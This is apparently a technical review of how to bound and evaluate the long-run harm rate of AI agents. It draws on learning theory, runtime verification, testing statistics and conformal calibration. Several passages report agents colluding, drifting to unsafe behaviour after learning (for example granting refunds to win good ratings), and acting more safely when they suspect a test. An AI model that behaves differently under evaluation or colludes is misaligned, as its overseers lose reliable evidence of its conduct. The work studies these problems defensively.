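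The ball gate accepted all 500 proposals and made no mistakes, but Scrivens had made the random changes about 30 times smaller for this test so that they fell inside the ball. The ball's radius was 0.0073, while the changes in the paper's standard setup have a typical length of about 0.155. All 500 of the smaller proposals were safe, so the system would have done just as well with no gate.

A single ball also limits how far the system can move, even if it accepts changes forever. A directed search inside the ball improved the controller's performance by about 3%. To go further, the system has to establish a new margin and ball around a new centre. Scrivens did this 42 times while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, using estimated values of L, and detected no violations in 200 steps. However, a stricter set of 50 test prompts found 20 violations that the simpler safety check had missed,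 so the result of zero false acceptances applies only to the simpler check.

### One harmful act among many harmless steps

A harm rate can be low because harm is rare or because the agent takes many harmless steps around each harmful one. In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) show how much the rate per step and the risk per task can differ. They divide an agent's work into episodes, such as individual user tasks, and assign each episode a loss of 1 if any harmful event occurs and 0 otherwise.

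Suppose every episode has 20 actions, and in half of the episodes the last action leaks private data. The fraction of harmful actions in an episode is at most 5%, but the expected episode loss is 50%. If the agent works through such episodes forever, R_n converges to 2.5%. Longer episodes can make the rate per step arbitrarily low while half of the users still suffer a leak.

The effect also appears in recorded runs. Yu and colleagues used 984 episodes from each of two 14-billion-parameter language models, on a benchmark where web pages and other tool outputs contain planted instructions. They set a gate to keep the average fraction of harmful steps within a budget of 5% or 10%, and compared it with no gate.

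| Model | Budget | Harmful-step rate with gate | Episode loss with gate | Episode loss without gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

In three of the four cases, the gate met its budget without reducing the episode loss. Gates that Yu and colleagues calibrated on episode loss kept the average loss within the budget, but most of those gates also had access to more of the agent's history, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of loss. Nobody has independently audited the labels of harmful events, either. But the dilution follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on either point.

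Counting by episode still doesn't measure severity. In these experiments, an unwanted message and an unauthorised payment both give a loss of 1. A harm rate likewise counts a wrong file name and a deleted database equally. If no harmful action can cause more than M in damage, the average damage per step is at most M × R_n. Without such a cap, a harm rate of zero is compatible with any amount of damage. Suppose the agent that does harm at perfect squares causes damage of t at each harmful step t. Its harm rate goes to zero, but its average damage per step grows roughly as √n/3 and is about 334 after a million steps.

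One can replace h_t with a measure of damage and bound its long-run average. Banerjee and Raju define risk similarly, as the expected magnitude of harm. But a long period without incidents can offset a single disaster in the average, so the bound doesn't limit the worst event unless the damage per step has a known maximum.

### Regret and PAC

Learning theorists have long studied how to count mistakes, and have developed a series of progressively stronger guarantees. Most of these guarantees concern reinforcement learning, where a learner tries out policies (rules for choosing actions) and improves them using the rewards it receives. The gap Δ_k is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policy the learner uses in episode k.

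The gap is zero for the best available policy, even if that policy does harm, and it reflects harm only to the extent that the reward does. It equals the per-step harm probability (Δ_k = p_k) when each episode is a single action, the reward is 1 for a harmless action and 0 for a harmful one, and some available policy never does harm.

The regret after T episodes is the sum of the gaps so far, Δ_1 + … + Δ_T. If it grows more slowly than T, the average gap goes to zero. In most standard problems, the best achievable worst-case regret grows roughly as √T. A learner with a gap of 1 in episodes whose number is a perfect square, and 0 in all others, has a regret of about √T. It matches the best achievable rate even though it uses the worst possible policy infinitely often.

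*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proves that for any high-probability regret bound that grows without limit, some algorithm satisfies the bound on some problem but makes infinitely many mistakes. In the paper's medical example, a system with optimal regret could still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment. A few severe complications can also add up to the same regret as many mild side effects.

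A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee bounds the number of mistakes, meaning episodes whose gap is above a chosen accuracy ε. For a chosen failure probability δ, an algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it makes at most F mistakes over an endless run, where F grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the size of the problem. On runs where the bound holds, the gap eventually stays at or below ε, so its limsup is at most ε.

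A PAC algorithm can have a gap of ε/2 in every episode. Many have a similar lasting gap because they are designed to stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best. In the simple case above, a learner whose harm probability is always 0.5% makes no mistakes at an accuracy of 1%, but it does harm infinitely often, by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma.

Dann and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee both an expected regret that grows more slowly than T and a finite PAC bound for small ε on every problem, even when there are only two actions. Suppose the first action succeeds slightly more often than the second, and the learner eventually gives up on the second. In a different problem where the second action is better, the learner has some chance of seeing the same early results and giving up on it too, so its expected regret there grows in proportion to T. To avoid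 this, the learner has to keep trying both actions forever, which means making infinitely many mistakes. If one of the actions is harmful, the exploration needed for low expected regret involves repeating it without end.

### Uniform-PAC and the last-iterate guarantee

Dann and colleagues introduced uniform-PAC to combine the advantages of PAC and regret bounds. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound on the number of mistakes holds for every accuracy ε at the same time. On runs where the bound holds, the gap converges to zero.

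This also bounds the regret. Suppose the number of episodes with a gap above ε is at most C/ε² for every ε. If we sort the gaps from largest to smallest, the k-th largest is at most √(C/k), since otherwise too many gaps would exceed that level. The gaps over T episodes therefore add up to at most 2√(CT), so the regret grows no faster than √T, with probability at least 1 − δ. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which concerns expected regret and so includes the runs where the bound fails.

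Earlier algorithms lacked this property. Some stopped improving at a fixed ε. Others used margins of uncertainty that grew with the total number of episodes, which made them return to every action infinitely often. The algorithm of Dann and colleagues uses margins based on the law of the iterated logarithm, which shrink like √(ln ln n / n), where n is the number of observations of an action.

Uniform-PAC still does not limit how late the last serious mistake can occur. The bound C/ε² allows up to 4C episodes with a gap above 0.5, and one of them could be the billionth episode. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a late failure could be catastrophic in a safety-critical application. Their guarantee bounds the gap itself. With probability at least 1 − δ, Δ_t ≤ F(t) in every round t, for a known function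 F. If F shrinks like a power of 1/t, up to logarithmic factors, this implies uniform-PAC. It also limits how late mistakes can occur, because when the bound holds, the gap cannot exceed ε once F has fallen below ε for good.

Liu and colleagues show that this guarantee is achievable, for example by permanently eliminating an action once the evidence against it is strong enough. With K actions, a simple algorithm of this kind has an F of order √(K ln(Kt/δ)/t). If the constant in front were 1, with ten actions and δ = 5%, F would be about 0.99 after 100 rounds, 0.35 after 1,000 and 0.014 after a million. The bound therefore permits almost any behaviour early on. Optimistic algorithms, which choose the action with the highest plausible value, can't achieve a near-optimal guarantee of this type, because they keep every action available and may go back to a bad one late in the run. This is true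 even of those that are nearly optimal in the uniform-PAC sense.

No algorithm can have an F that shrinks faster than about 1/√t on every problem. If p_t is 1/√t, the expected number of harmful actions is about 2,000 in the first million steps and infinite over all steps. So even the strongest of these guarantees doesn't, by itself, imply that harm ever stops. It does imply this if there is a smallest positive gap, as there is with finitely many actions. Once F is below that gap, the learner can use only the best actions, and in the simple case these are harmless.

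The guarantees are also far from covering the systems people now deploy as agents. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys results from 2018 to 2025, using a PAC definition that covers only the quality of the policy at the end of learning. For problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the smallest sufficient number of episodes is of order SAH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and an ε of 1 out of a maximum reward of 20, this expression equals 80 million. Researchers have extended uniform-PAC to some problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Steier lists as an open problem how to obtain it for over-parameterised models under conditions that can be checked from data.

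## Can an evaluation confirm or refute a bound on the limit?

An evaluation stops after some number of steps n, and its record consists of the harm indicators h_1 to h_n. No such record can confirm or refute a bound below 100% on the limsup of the harm rate unless the evaluator assumes something about the agent's later behaviour.

To prove this, take any record with k harmful actions and any number v from 0 to 1. The record has a continuation that makes the limsup exactly v. Write ⌊x⌋ for the largest whole number that is at most x. Let the j-th action after the record be harmful if ⌊jv⌋ is greater than ⌊(j − 1)v⌋, and harmless otherwise. For v = 0.3, the harmful actions come at j = 4, 7, 10, 14 and so on. The first j new actions include exactly ⌊jv⌋ harmful ones, so

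R_(n+j) = (k + ⌊jv⌋) / (n + j)

As j grows, this rate tends to v, and so the limsup is v.

A bound of 1% holds on the continuation with v = 0 and fails on the one with v = 1. Both continuations are possible after a billion actions, whether those actions were all harmless or all harmful, and a longer record doesn't narrow the possible values of v.

A single prefix with a rate above 1%, however, refutes the always guarantee that R_n is at most 1% for every n. No finite record can confirm this guarantee either, because even after 10,000 harmless actions, 102 harmful ones in a row would push the rate above 1%.

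### Safety and liveness properties

Computer scientists who verify programs met this asymmetry long ago. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such runs. They define two kinds of property:

- A safety property is one where every run outside the set has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into the set. An example is that two processes never use the same resource at once.
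- A liveness property is one where every finite prefix has some continuation that puts the run in the set. An example is that the program eventually finishes.

"Safety" here is a technical term unrelated to harm. The always guarantee is a safety property, but a limsup bound on harm is a liveness property, because any finite prefix can be continued with v = 0 to satisfy the bound. The opposite claim, that the limsup is above 1%, is also a liveness property, since continuing with v = 1 satisfies it. A limsup bound also meets a stricter definition, absolute liveness, which Alpern and Schneider credit to A. P. Sistla. It requires that a run with the property still has it after any finite prefix is added to the front, which is true here because a prefix doesn't affect the limsup.

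Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose an operator requires that R_n never exceed 5% after step 1,000 and that its limsup be at most 1%. A record can refute only the first condition, which is the safety property. To prove a safety property, one usually looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one has to show that the program makes progress towards the required outcome and cannot delay it forever. Both proofs are about the program itself, so they require knowledge of how it works.

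Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, extend these definitions from sets of runs to quantities. They imagine a "ghost monitor" that watches a run and tracks every value the quantity could still take. For a server's long-run average response time, this set of values never shrinks, so the monitor can never reject a claim that the average is at least v or a claim that it is at most v. The same is true of the limsup of R_n, because every value from 0 to 1 stays possible forever. The highest rate that R_n ever reaches is easier to monitor, since a single rate above 1% refutes the claim that it is at most 1%.

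Allowing for some error doesn't help. Henzinger and colleagues define approximate safety, where the monitor may miss a violation smaller than a chosen margin. But after a long harmless record, the limsup could still be 1, so any margin below 1 is too small.

A finite record is much more informative about a discounted harm rate, in which each step counts slightly less than the one before. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, show that a monitor can reject both wrong upper bounds and wrong lower bounds on a discounted sum. For example, if each step has 99.9% of the weight of the previous one, the steps after the first 4,603 carry about 1% of the total weight, so the record up to that point fixes the discounted rate to within one percentage point. However, an agent that turns permanently harmful at step 5,000 would still have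 a very low discounted harm rate.

Boker and colleagues also study systems modelled completely as a finite set of states with a number attached to each transition. If the number is 1 for a harmful transition and 0 otherwise, one can compute the highest long-run harm rate reachable from each state. A record can then confirm a bound of 1% by showing that the system has entered a state from which no path averages more than, say, 0.5%. An agent built on a large language model has far too many states for this, so evaluators have to rely on statistical assumptions instead.

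### When a test does bound the limit

The simplest assumptions are that the agent is frozen and that its tasks are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the same in testing and deployment. Suppose also that each task counts as one step and that the agent starts each task afresh. Then every step has the same harm probability p, and the limsup equals p by the law of large numbers, so an estimate of p is also an estimate of the limit.

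If the agent does no harm in n trials, how large could p still be? The probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This "rule of three" gives a 95% upper limit on p. A limit of 1% takes 299 clean trials, a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995, and a limit of 0.01% takes 29,956. If one trial is harmful, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n.

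The 95% describes the method. If p were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty tests of 3,000 trials would find no harmful actions. Evidence against a bound is also statistical. If p were 1%, we would expect about 30 harmful actions in 3,000 trials, with a standard deviation of 5.4, so a count of 60 would be strong evidence that p is above 1%.

Dependence between trials weakens these conclusions, sometimes drastically. Suppose the 3,000 trials come from 30 users with 100 tasks each, and an agent that harms a user in one task harms that user in all 100. The test then contains only 30 independent trials, and if no harm is observed, the upper limit is 9.5% rather than 0.1%.

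R_n can converge even if the outcomes aren't independent. By Birkhoff's ergodic theorem of 1931, R_n converges almost surely if the outcomes are stationary, meaning that their statistics are the same whichever step one starts from. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the limit may differ from run to run.

For example, suppose an agent has two modes, a harmless one and one in which it does harm at 10% of steps. It starts in either mode with equal probability, and at each step it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching. Its harm rate almost surely converges to 5%. But it has about a 37% chance of starting in the harmless mode and staying there for the first 3,000 steps. An evaluator who applied the rule of three to that record would put the agent's harm rate below 0.1%.

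A known speed of convergence would solve this problem. Suppose a theorem guarantees, with 95% probability, that R_n is within 5/√n of its limit. After a million steps, the distance is at most 0.5 percentage points. An observed rate of 0.3% would then imply a limit of at most 0.8%, and an observed rate of 2% would imply a limit of at least 1.5%, which contradicts a bound of 1%.

If R_n is always within a known distance of its limit, a bound on the limit implies a bound at every step, like the one Lekeufack and colleagues prove, and one prefix can refute that bound. However, the distance has to come from knowledge of the agent and its environment. A finite record can show that an assumed distance is too small, but it can't show that the distance will hold from now on.

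### Why learning breaks the link

An agent that learns after release is no longer the agent that was tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe such a system by an internal state that is updated at each turn, so the same request can have different output probabilities on different days. The inputs also change, because users react to what the agent did earlier and the agent chooses some of its own inputs when it decides which tool to call. Two copies with different users can also come to behave differently, so a test of one may provide little evidence about the other.

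The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how this could happen without any attack, using a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. Users sometimes push back when CodeBot refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it may start to give in more often.

One of the article's proposed responses is a drift bound, which would keep the deployed model within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. An evaluation could then support a bound on the limit, provided that the distance restricts the total rise in harm probability. For example, if the tested harm probability is at most 0.1% and learning can never raise it by more than 0.2 percentage points in total, the limsup is at most 0.3%. A cap on the size of each update would not be enough, because an increase of one ten-millionth per step adds up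 to 10 percentage points after a million steps. The article notes that none of its proposals is fully developed.

If the model is tested continuously and also learns from its tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming any safer.

### Evaluating trajectories instead of snapshots

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study how a learning system's behaviour changes over time. They summarise its behaviour at any moment as a profile of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). A trajectory is how this profile changes during deployment.

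Their first goal, landscape characterisation, is to map the profiles a system could reach and how probable each is under ordinary use or under attack. Their second, trajectory forecasting, is to predict where a particular copy is heading, given its current state and its upcoming inputs. They consider the map more useful against harmless-looking drift, and the forecast more useful against an attacker who steers the system step by step.

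To build the map, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long series of sessions in a sandbox. They could script the inputs, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals they would switch learning off and measure the profile. They would also use the results to train a monitor that makes the forecasts.

Pacchiardi and colleagues concede two obstacles that might be fundamental. A learning system may be chaotic, so that tiny differences in its early experience grow until prediction becomes impossible. It may also have several attractors, which are regions of behaviour that it settles into and tends not to leave. Every sandbox run could end in a benign attractor while some rare sequence of inputs leads to a dangerous one. One pair of diverging runs demonstrates chaos, and one run that ends somewhere new demonstrates another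 attractor, but no number of runs can rule out either.

They also answer five objections:

- General-purpose learning systems may be impossible to design without these obstacles. They accept that this may be true, and reply that only experiments of the kind they propose could show it.
- Users already build so many different agents that developers can't test them all before release. They agree, and regard their proposal as part of the solution.
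- Existing output filters may be enough. They reply that filters can miss newly learned behaviour, or catch it too late.
- Developers already use fine-tuning and red-teaming to explore possible behaviours. They reply that these methods ignore the particular experiences a deployed copy will have.
- Researchers in online learning already test a system after every update. They reply that this is infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user.

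The answer to the first objection is the weakest because it gives no reason to expect success. The proposal also targets finite horizons. A good forecast for the next 10,000 steps is valuable, but it doesn't bound the limsup. As they point out, even when randomness leads a system to stable long-run statistics from any starting point, this implies nothing about how the system behaves over a finite period.

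They suggest using a contractive update rule, under which the difference between two copies of a system shrinks with each update if both receive the same inputs. Early experience then fades at a known speed. If the inputs were also stable, the rule could provide the speed of convergence, which a finite record does not. They also suggest limiting how much experience a system may accumulate, and pausing or reversing its learning when forecasts become unreliable.

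### How much drift have experiments found?

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety before and after agents changed themselves in several ways. In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it had learned, while its weights stayed fixed. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with the stored strategies in its context. In another experiment, an automatic search spent 20 iterations improving a coding agent's workflow, the sequence of model calls that produces an answer.

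*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that could solve mathematics problems directly or use a coding tool at a higher cost. Before each test on hard problems, the model worked through some easy ones that didn't require the tool, and this history stayed in its context. One version had extra training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and tool use.

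| Experiment | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 3 rounds (Shao and colleagues) | Refusal of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| | Success of harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow, 20 iterations (Shao and colleagues) | Refusal of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| | Success of harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% |
| Easy problems, 5 rounds, extra training (Han and colleagues) | Tool use on hard problems | 57.3% | 17.2% |
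| | Accuracy on hard problems | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| Easy problems, 5 rounds, no extra training (Han and colleagues) | Tool use on hard problems | 45.2% | 24.8% |
| | Accuracy on hard problems | 54.8% | 50.3% |

The memory result shows how quickly a test at release could become out of date. Suppose that 1% of an agent's requests are harmful ones like those in the experiment, and that it does no other harm. Its harm rate is then 0.006% before the three rounds and 0.206% after them. A test of 3,000 trials at release would find no harm about 84% of the time, and that result would put an upper limit of 0.1% on the harm rate. After three rounds of ordinary work, the actual rate would be about twice that limit.

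The Oxford Martin article distinguishes memory from weight updates, partly because one can delete a harmful document from memory. But this agent's memories were strategies for ordinary programming, so there may be no obviously harmful entry to delete. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules only partly helped, raising refusals to 66.9% and lowering the success rate of harmful requests to 13.1%.

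Drift can be gradual or sudden. When Shao and colleagues let two 7-billion-parameter models train themselves on coding tasks for 200 steps, and tested them every ten steps, the share of safe responses gradually declined. In a 100-round simulation, a customer-service agent with a memory stayed stable until its safety collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. An evaluation that ended at round 50 would have missed the collapse. However, each check used only ten queries, and even ten safe answers out of ten would give an upper confidence limit of 26% on the harm rate.

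The direction of drift depends on what the agent experiences. Han and colleagues also had eight agents decide repeatedly whether to collude, after training that discouraged it. Collusion succeeded only if enough agents joined in. When two or four were enough, early successes led more agents to collude in later rounds. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged them. This resembles the problem of several attractors, since agents with the same training behaved differently in different environments.

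These experiments are strong evidence that p_t can change a lot after release. They are much weaker evidence about how often this happens in real deployments, because the researchers designed the experiences, and tool use and collusion in a game are only loosely related to harm. They also can't show where the drift ends. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of another model, GPT-4.1-mini, fell from 32.5% to 19.7% in two rounds but had risen to 25.5% after five.

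### Retesting after every change

If a test expires when the agent changes, an operator could freeze each new version and test it again. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, prove how many live episodes this takes at a minimum. Let q be the new version's true probability of harm per episode, and q* the highest acceptable one. The test may approve an unsafe version with probability at most α, and must approve this version with probability at least 1 − β. If the episodes are independent, the expected number is at least

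kl(1 − β, α) / kl(q, q*)

where kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), a measure of how easily data can tell two probabilities apart. For q* = 0.1%, α = 5% and an approval probability of 90%, the formula gives:

| True harm probability | Minimum expected number of episodes |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 3,500 |
| 0.05% | about 15,500 |
| 0.09% | about 459,000 |

The rule of three gives a smaller number because it does not account for the chance of rejecting a good agent. A version with a harm probability of 0.05% would complete 2,995 trials without harm only 22% of the time. If an agent handles 1,000 episodes a day and updates every night, a proper test of each nightly version would take about as many episodes as the agent handles in 15 days.

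Old logs can sometimes reduce the number of agent calls an evaluation needs. Zhao and colleagues replay a logged episode under the changed system until it would first act differently from the original, then run only the remainder from a saved state. They tried this on two proposed gates that block risky actions and let the agent try again. The log of 7,200 episodes wasn't enough on its own to determine whether either gate met a harm limit of 25%. With the extra runs, they reached the same decisions as in live tests, using about half the agent calls of a live test large enough to decide both.

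Reusing the old log saves much less when the model itself changes. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, so none of the logged results could be reused for it. Learning that updates the weights may have a similar effect, although a small update might leave more episodes unchanged.

An endless series of retests could guarantee a bound on the limsup if the chance of approving an unsafe version falls fast enough, for example to 5%/k² for the k-th version. These chances have a finite sum, so, as with Scrivens's gates, almost surely only finitely many unsafe versions pass. If approved versions keep replacing earlier ones, then from some point on every version in use is acceptable, and the limsup is at most q*. This requires each version to stay frozen while it is in use and to be given the same kinds of task as in its test. An agent that learns during every session would satisfy neither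 condition.

### Agents that suspect a test

The rule of three also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in deployment. Suppose an agent is always harmless when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in a fraction s of test episodes but never in deployment. If its harm probability in deployment is p, its harm probability in the test is (1 − s)p. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on p is 0.1%/(1 − s), which is 1% if the agent suspects 90% of the tests and 10% if it suspects 99%. If it suspects all of them, the test gives no information about p.

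If the agent were equally suspicious in the test and in deployment, the test would be representative again. More generally, Zhao and colleagues state that when signs of oversight affect an agent, test results carry over only to deployments whose signs also occurred in the test. They also found that such signs can affect an agent. After they announced a gate in the agent's prompt, 181 of 400 episodes ended in an abort, more than predicted from the logs without an announcement. With an unannounced gate, the results remained consistent with the prediction. This experiment tested an explicit notice, so it doesn't measure how often agents become suspicious on their own.

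Learning could widen the gap between an agent's behavior in evaluations and in deployment. In another scenario from the Oxford Martin article, a model learns that formal questions and systematic probing are typical of evaluations and becomes more cautious only when it encounters them. Frequent retests would give it more examples to learn from. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a system might explore their sandboxes differently if it noticed the evaluation.

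*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists monitoring during use and incident investigation alongside audits before deployment. Monitoring during use records what the agent does under real conditions, so it avoids much of the gap between test and deployment. But users are exposed to any harm while the record grows, and the record still covers only a prefix of the agent's run.

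## How do calibration methods reach a long-run error rate, and what does it cost to meet it at every step?

A calibration method adjusts a system's outputs after each mistake, whereas an evaluation only measures the error rate. Some calibration methods force the long-run error rate to a chosen level on any sequence of data, even one picked by an adversary. These methods work only if someone reveals the right answer after every step and the system has some output that is certain not to be wrong.

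### Prediction sets

A model that forecasts tomorrow's temperature could output a single number, such as 14 °C, or a range, such as 11 to 17 °C. The range is a prediction set, a set of candidate answers meant to contain the true one. Statisticians call it miscoverage when the true answer lies outside the set. Let e_t be 1 if this happens at step t and 0 otherwise. It corresponds to an agent's harm indicator h_t, and the aim is to keep the running average of e_t near a target α, such as 5%.

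Conformal prediction builds such sets around any model. A score measures how much a candidate answer disagrees with the model, for example by its distance from the forecast, and the set contains every candidate whose score is at most a threshold q. Suppose there are 99 past scores and the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Then the score of the next true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. If q is the 95th smallest past score, the set contains the true answer with probability 95%.

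*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that under exchangeability, misses are independent across steps, even though the sets at different steps reuse the same past data. The running miscoverage rate therefore converges to α by the law of large numbers.

Exchangeability fails when users, markets or the model itself change. Srinivas (2025) points out in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* that on arbitrary data, no method can guarantee coverage at a single step unless its set contains every possible answer, because the next answer may fall outside any smaller set. A method can still aim for the right average coverage over time.

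### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, showed how to reach that average without any assumption about the data. Their original method adjusts the nominal error level. Later papers adjust the threshold directly, which makes the proof shorter:

q_(t+1) = q_t + η(e_t − α)

The operator chooses a positive step size η. With α = 5% and η = 0.01, a miss raises the threshold by 0.0095 and a hit lowers it by 0.0005. These movements balance at 19 hits for every miss, which is a miscoverage rate of 5%.

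For the proof, suppose that all scores lie between 0 and B, and that the threshold starts in this range. Let D_T be the number of misses in the first T steps minus αT. Adding up the updates gives

q_(T+1) − q_1 = η × D_T

The threshold can't move far. At B or above, the set is full and cannot miss, so the threshold falls. Below 0, the set is empty and must miss, so the threshold rises. Since no single step is larger than η, the threshold stays between −η and B + η, and its distance from q_1 is at most B + η. Therefore

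|D_T| ≤ (B + η)/η

Dividing by T shows that the miscoverage rate converges to α, so its limsup is α. Like the theorem of Lekeufack and colleagues, the bound also gives an explicit guarantee at every T. With B = 1 and η = 0.01, the number of misses can exceed αT by at most 101.

| Steps | Highest miscoverage rate the bound allows (α = 5%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 15.1% |
| 10,000 | 6.01% |
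| 100,000 | 5.101% |

The bound's early weakness reflects how badly the method can perform at the start. If the threshold starts at 0 and every true answer has a score of 1, the first 106 sets all miss the true answer. Gibbs and Candès likewise argue that the bound is roughly tight just after the start unless one assumes something about how good the starting value is.

An operator who worries only about too many misses can get a much better guarantee by starting with the full set. If q_1 = B, the threshold never rises more than η(1 − α) above its starting point, so D_T is at most 1 − α. The number of misses is then always less than αT + 1. The drawback is a slow start. At 0.0005 per step, the threshold needs 200 steps without a miss to fall from 1 to 0.9.

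A larger step also tightens the bound. With η = 1 the excess is at most 2, but each miss raises the threshold by 0.95, almost the whole range of the scores. Gibbs and Candès describe this as a trade-off between adaptability and stability, and chose a step of 0.005 for their version. They tested it on forecasts of stock volatility with α = 10%. Over two-year windows, coverage stayed within the range that independent coin tosses would produce, while a method with a fixed level failed badly on some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Their method did far better than its theorem guarantees, which with these settings would have allowed 181 extra misses.

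The bound on D_T is two-sided. If the model is so good that its sets rarely miss, the threshold keeps falling until they miss at the target rate. This is useful for prediction sets, because smaller sets are more informative. Applied to a safeguard on an agent, the same rule would relax the safeguard until the error rate rose to the target.

### Meeting the average with useless sets

A method can easily reach a 5% miscoverage rate without looking at the data by outputting the full set 19 times, then the empty set once, and repeating. The rate is exactly 5% after every 20 steps and below 5% in between, so the method satisfies even the strict always guarantee. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a trivial method of this kind in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) include it as a baseline in *Online Conformal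 Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* and call its sets "practically useless".

Serious methods can show milder forms of the same problem. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona compared several methods on American Express stock prices, with a coverage target of 95%. A betting-based method reached 92.0% overall, but its coverage fell below 75% in some 100-day windows, and it once missed 15 times in a row. A variant of adaptive conformal inference that tunes its own step size reached 95.6%, but at least a tenth of its intervals were infinitely wide.

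With a fixed step size, the sets never settle, even in the easiest case, where the data are independent draws from one distribution and the model no longer changes. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that in this case, if α is a rational number, the method almost surely produces sets with 0% coverage infinitely often and sets with 100% coverage infinitely often. This result describes only the limit. With η = 0.01, a threshold at 0.95 would need more than 1,900 answers in a row without a miss to fall below zero, even as its sets kept shrinking, so an operator would probably never see it happen.

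Shrinking the step over time solves this. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the threshold converges to the right value on such data, provided that this value is unique. If the scores also have a continuous distribution, the coverage of each individual set converges to 1 − α. The long-run bound becomes looser in exchange:

|D_T| / T ≤ (B + η_1) / (η_T × T)

With B = 1 and η_t = t^(−0.6), the right-hand side is 12.6 percentage points at step 1,000 and 2.0 at step 100,000. Small step sizes also make the method slow to react when the data change, so Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee that lets the operator raise the step size again after a suspected change. Convergence to α still holds if these resets are rare enough and the step size doesn't shrink too quickly between them.

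### Why tighter control has a price

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, calculate how much of this trade-off is unavoidable. They require a method to satisfy

|D_T| ≤ κ × T^(1−β)

for every T, on every sequence of data. The constant κ is fixed, and β is between 0 and 1. A larger β is stricter, and β = 1 is the constant bound that adaptive conformal inference satisfies with a fixed step.

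To measure the cost, they suppose that the data happen to be independent draws from one distribution. They compare the method with an oracle, an ideal predictor that knows this distribution and misses with probability exactly α at every step. The cost is the expected number of steps at which the true answer is in one of their two sets but not the other. The smallest cost that any method can guarantee is of order

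T^max(1/2, β)

It therefore stays at √T up to β = 1/2 and then rises, a change that they call a phase transition.

Part of this loss would occur even without any constraint, because the threshold has to be learned. A threshold estimated from t past scores has a coverage error of about 1/√t, and these errors add up to order √T over T steps.

The rest comes from chance. The oracle's misses are independent, like tosses of a biased coin, so its D_T has a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)T), or 218 misses after a million steps with α = 5%. The table compares this standard deviation with the permitted deviation for κ = 1. The last two columns ignore constant factors, so only their relative sizes matter.

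| β | Permitted deviation after a million steps | Order of the smallest cost | Order of the cost of adaptive conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15,849 | 1,000 | 7,943 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 |
| 0.7 | 63 | 15,849 | 125,893 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

When β is below 1/2, the permitted range grows faster than the random fluctuations. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the oracle leaves this range only finitely often, and the expected number of corrections stays bounded however long the run lasts.

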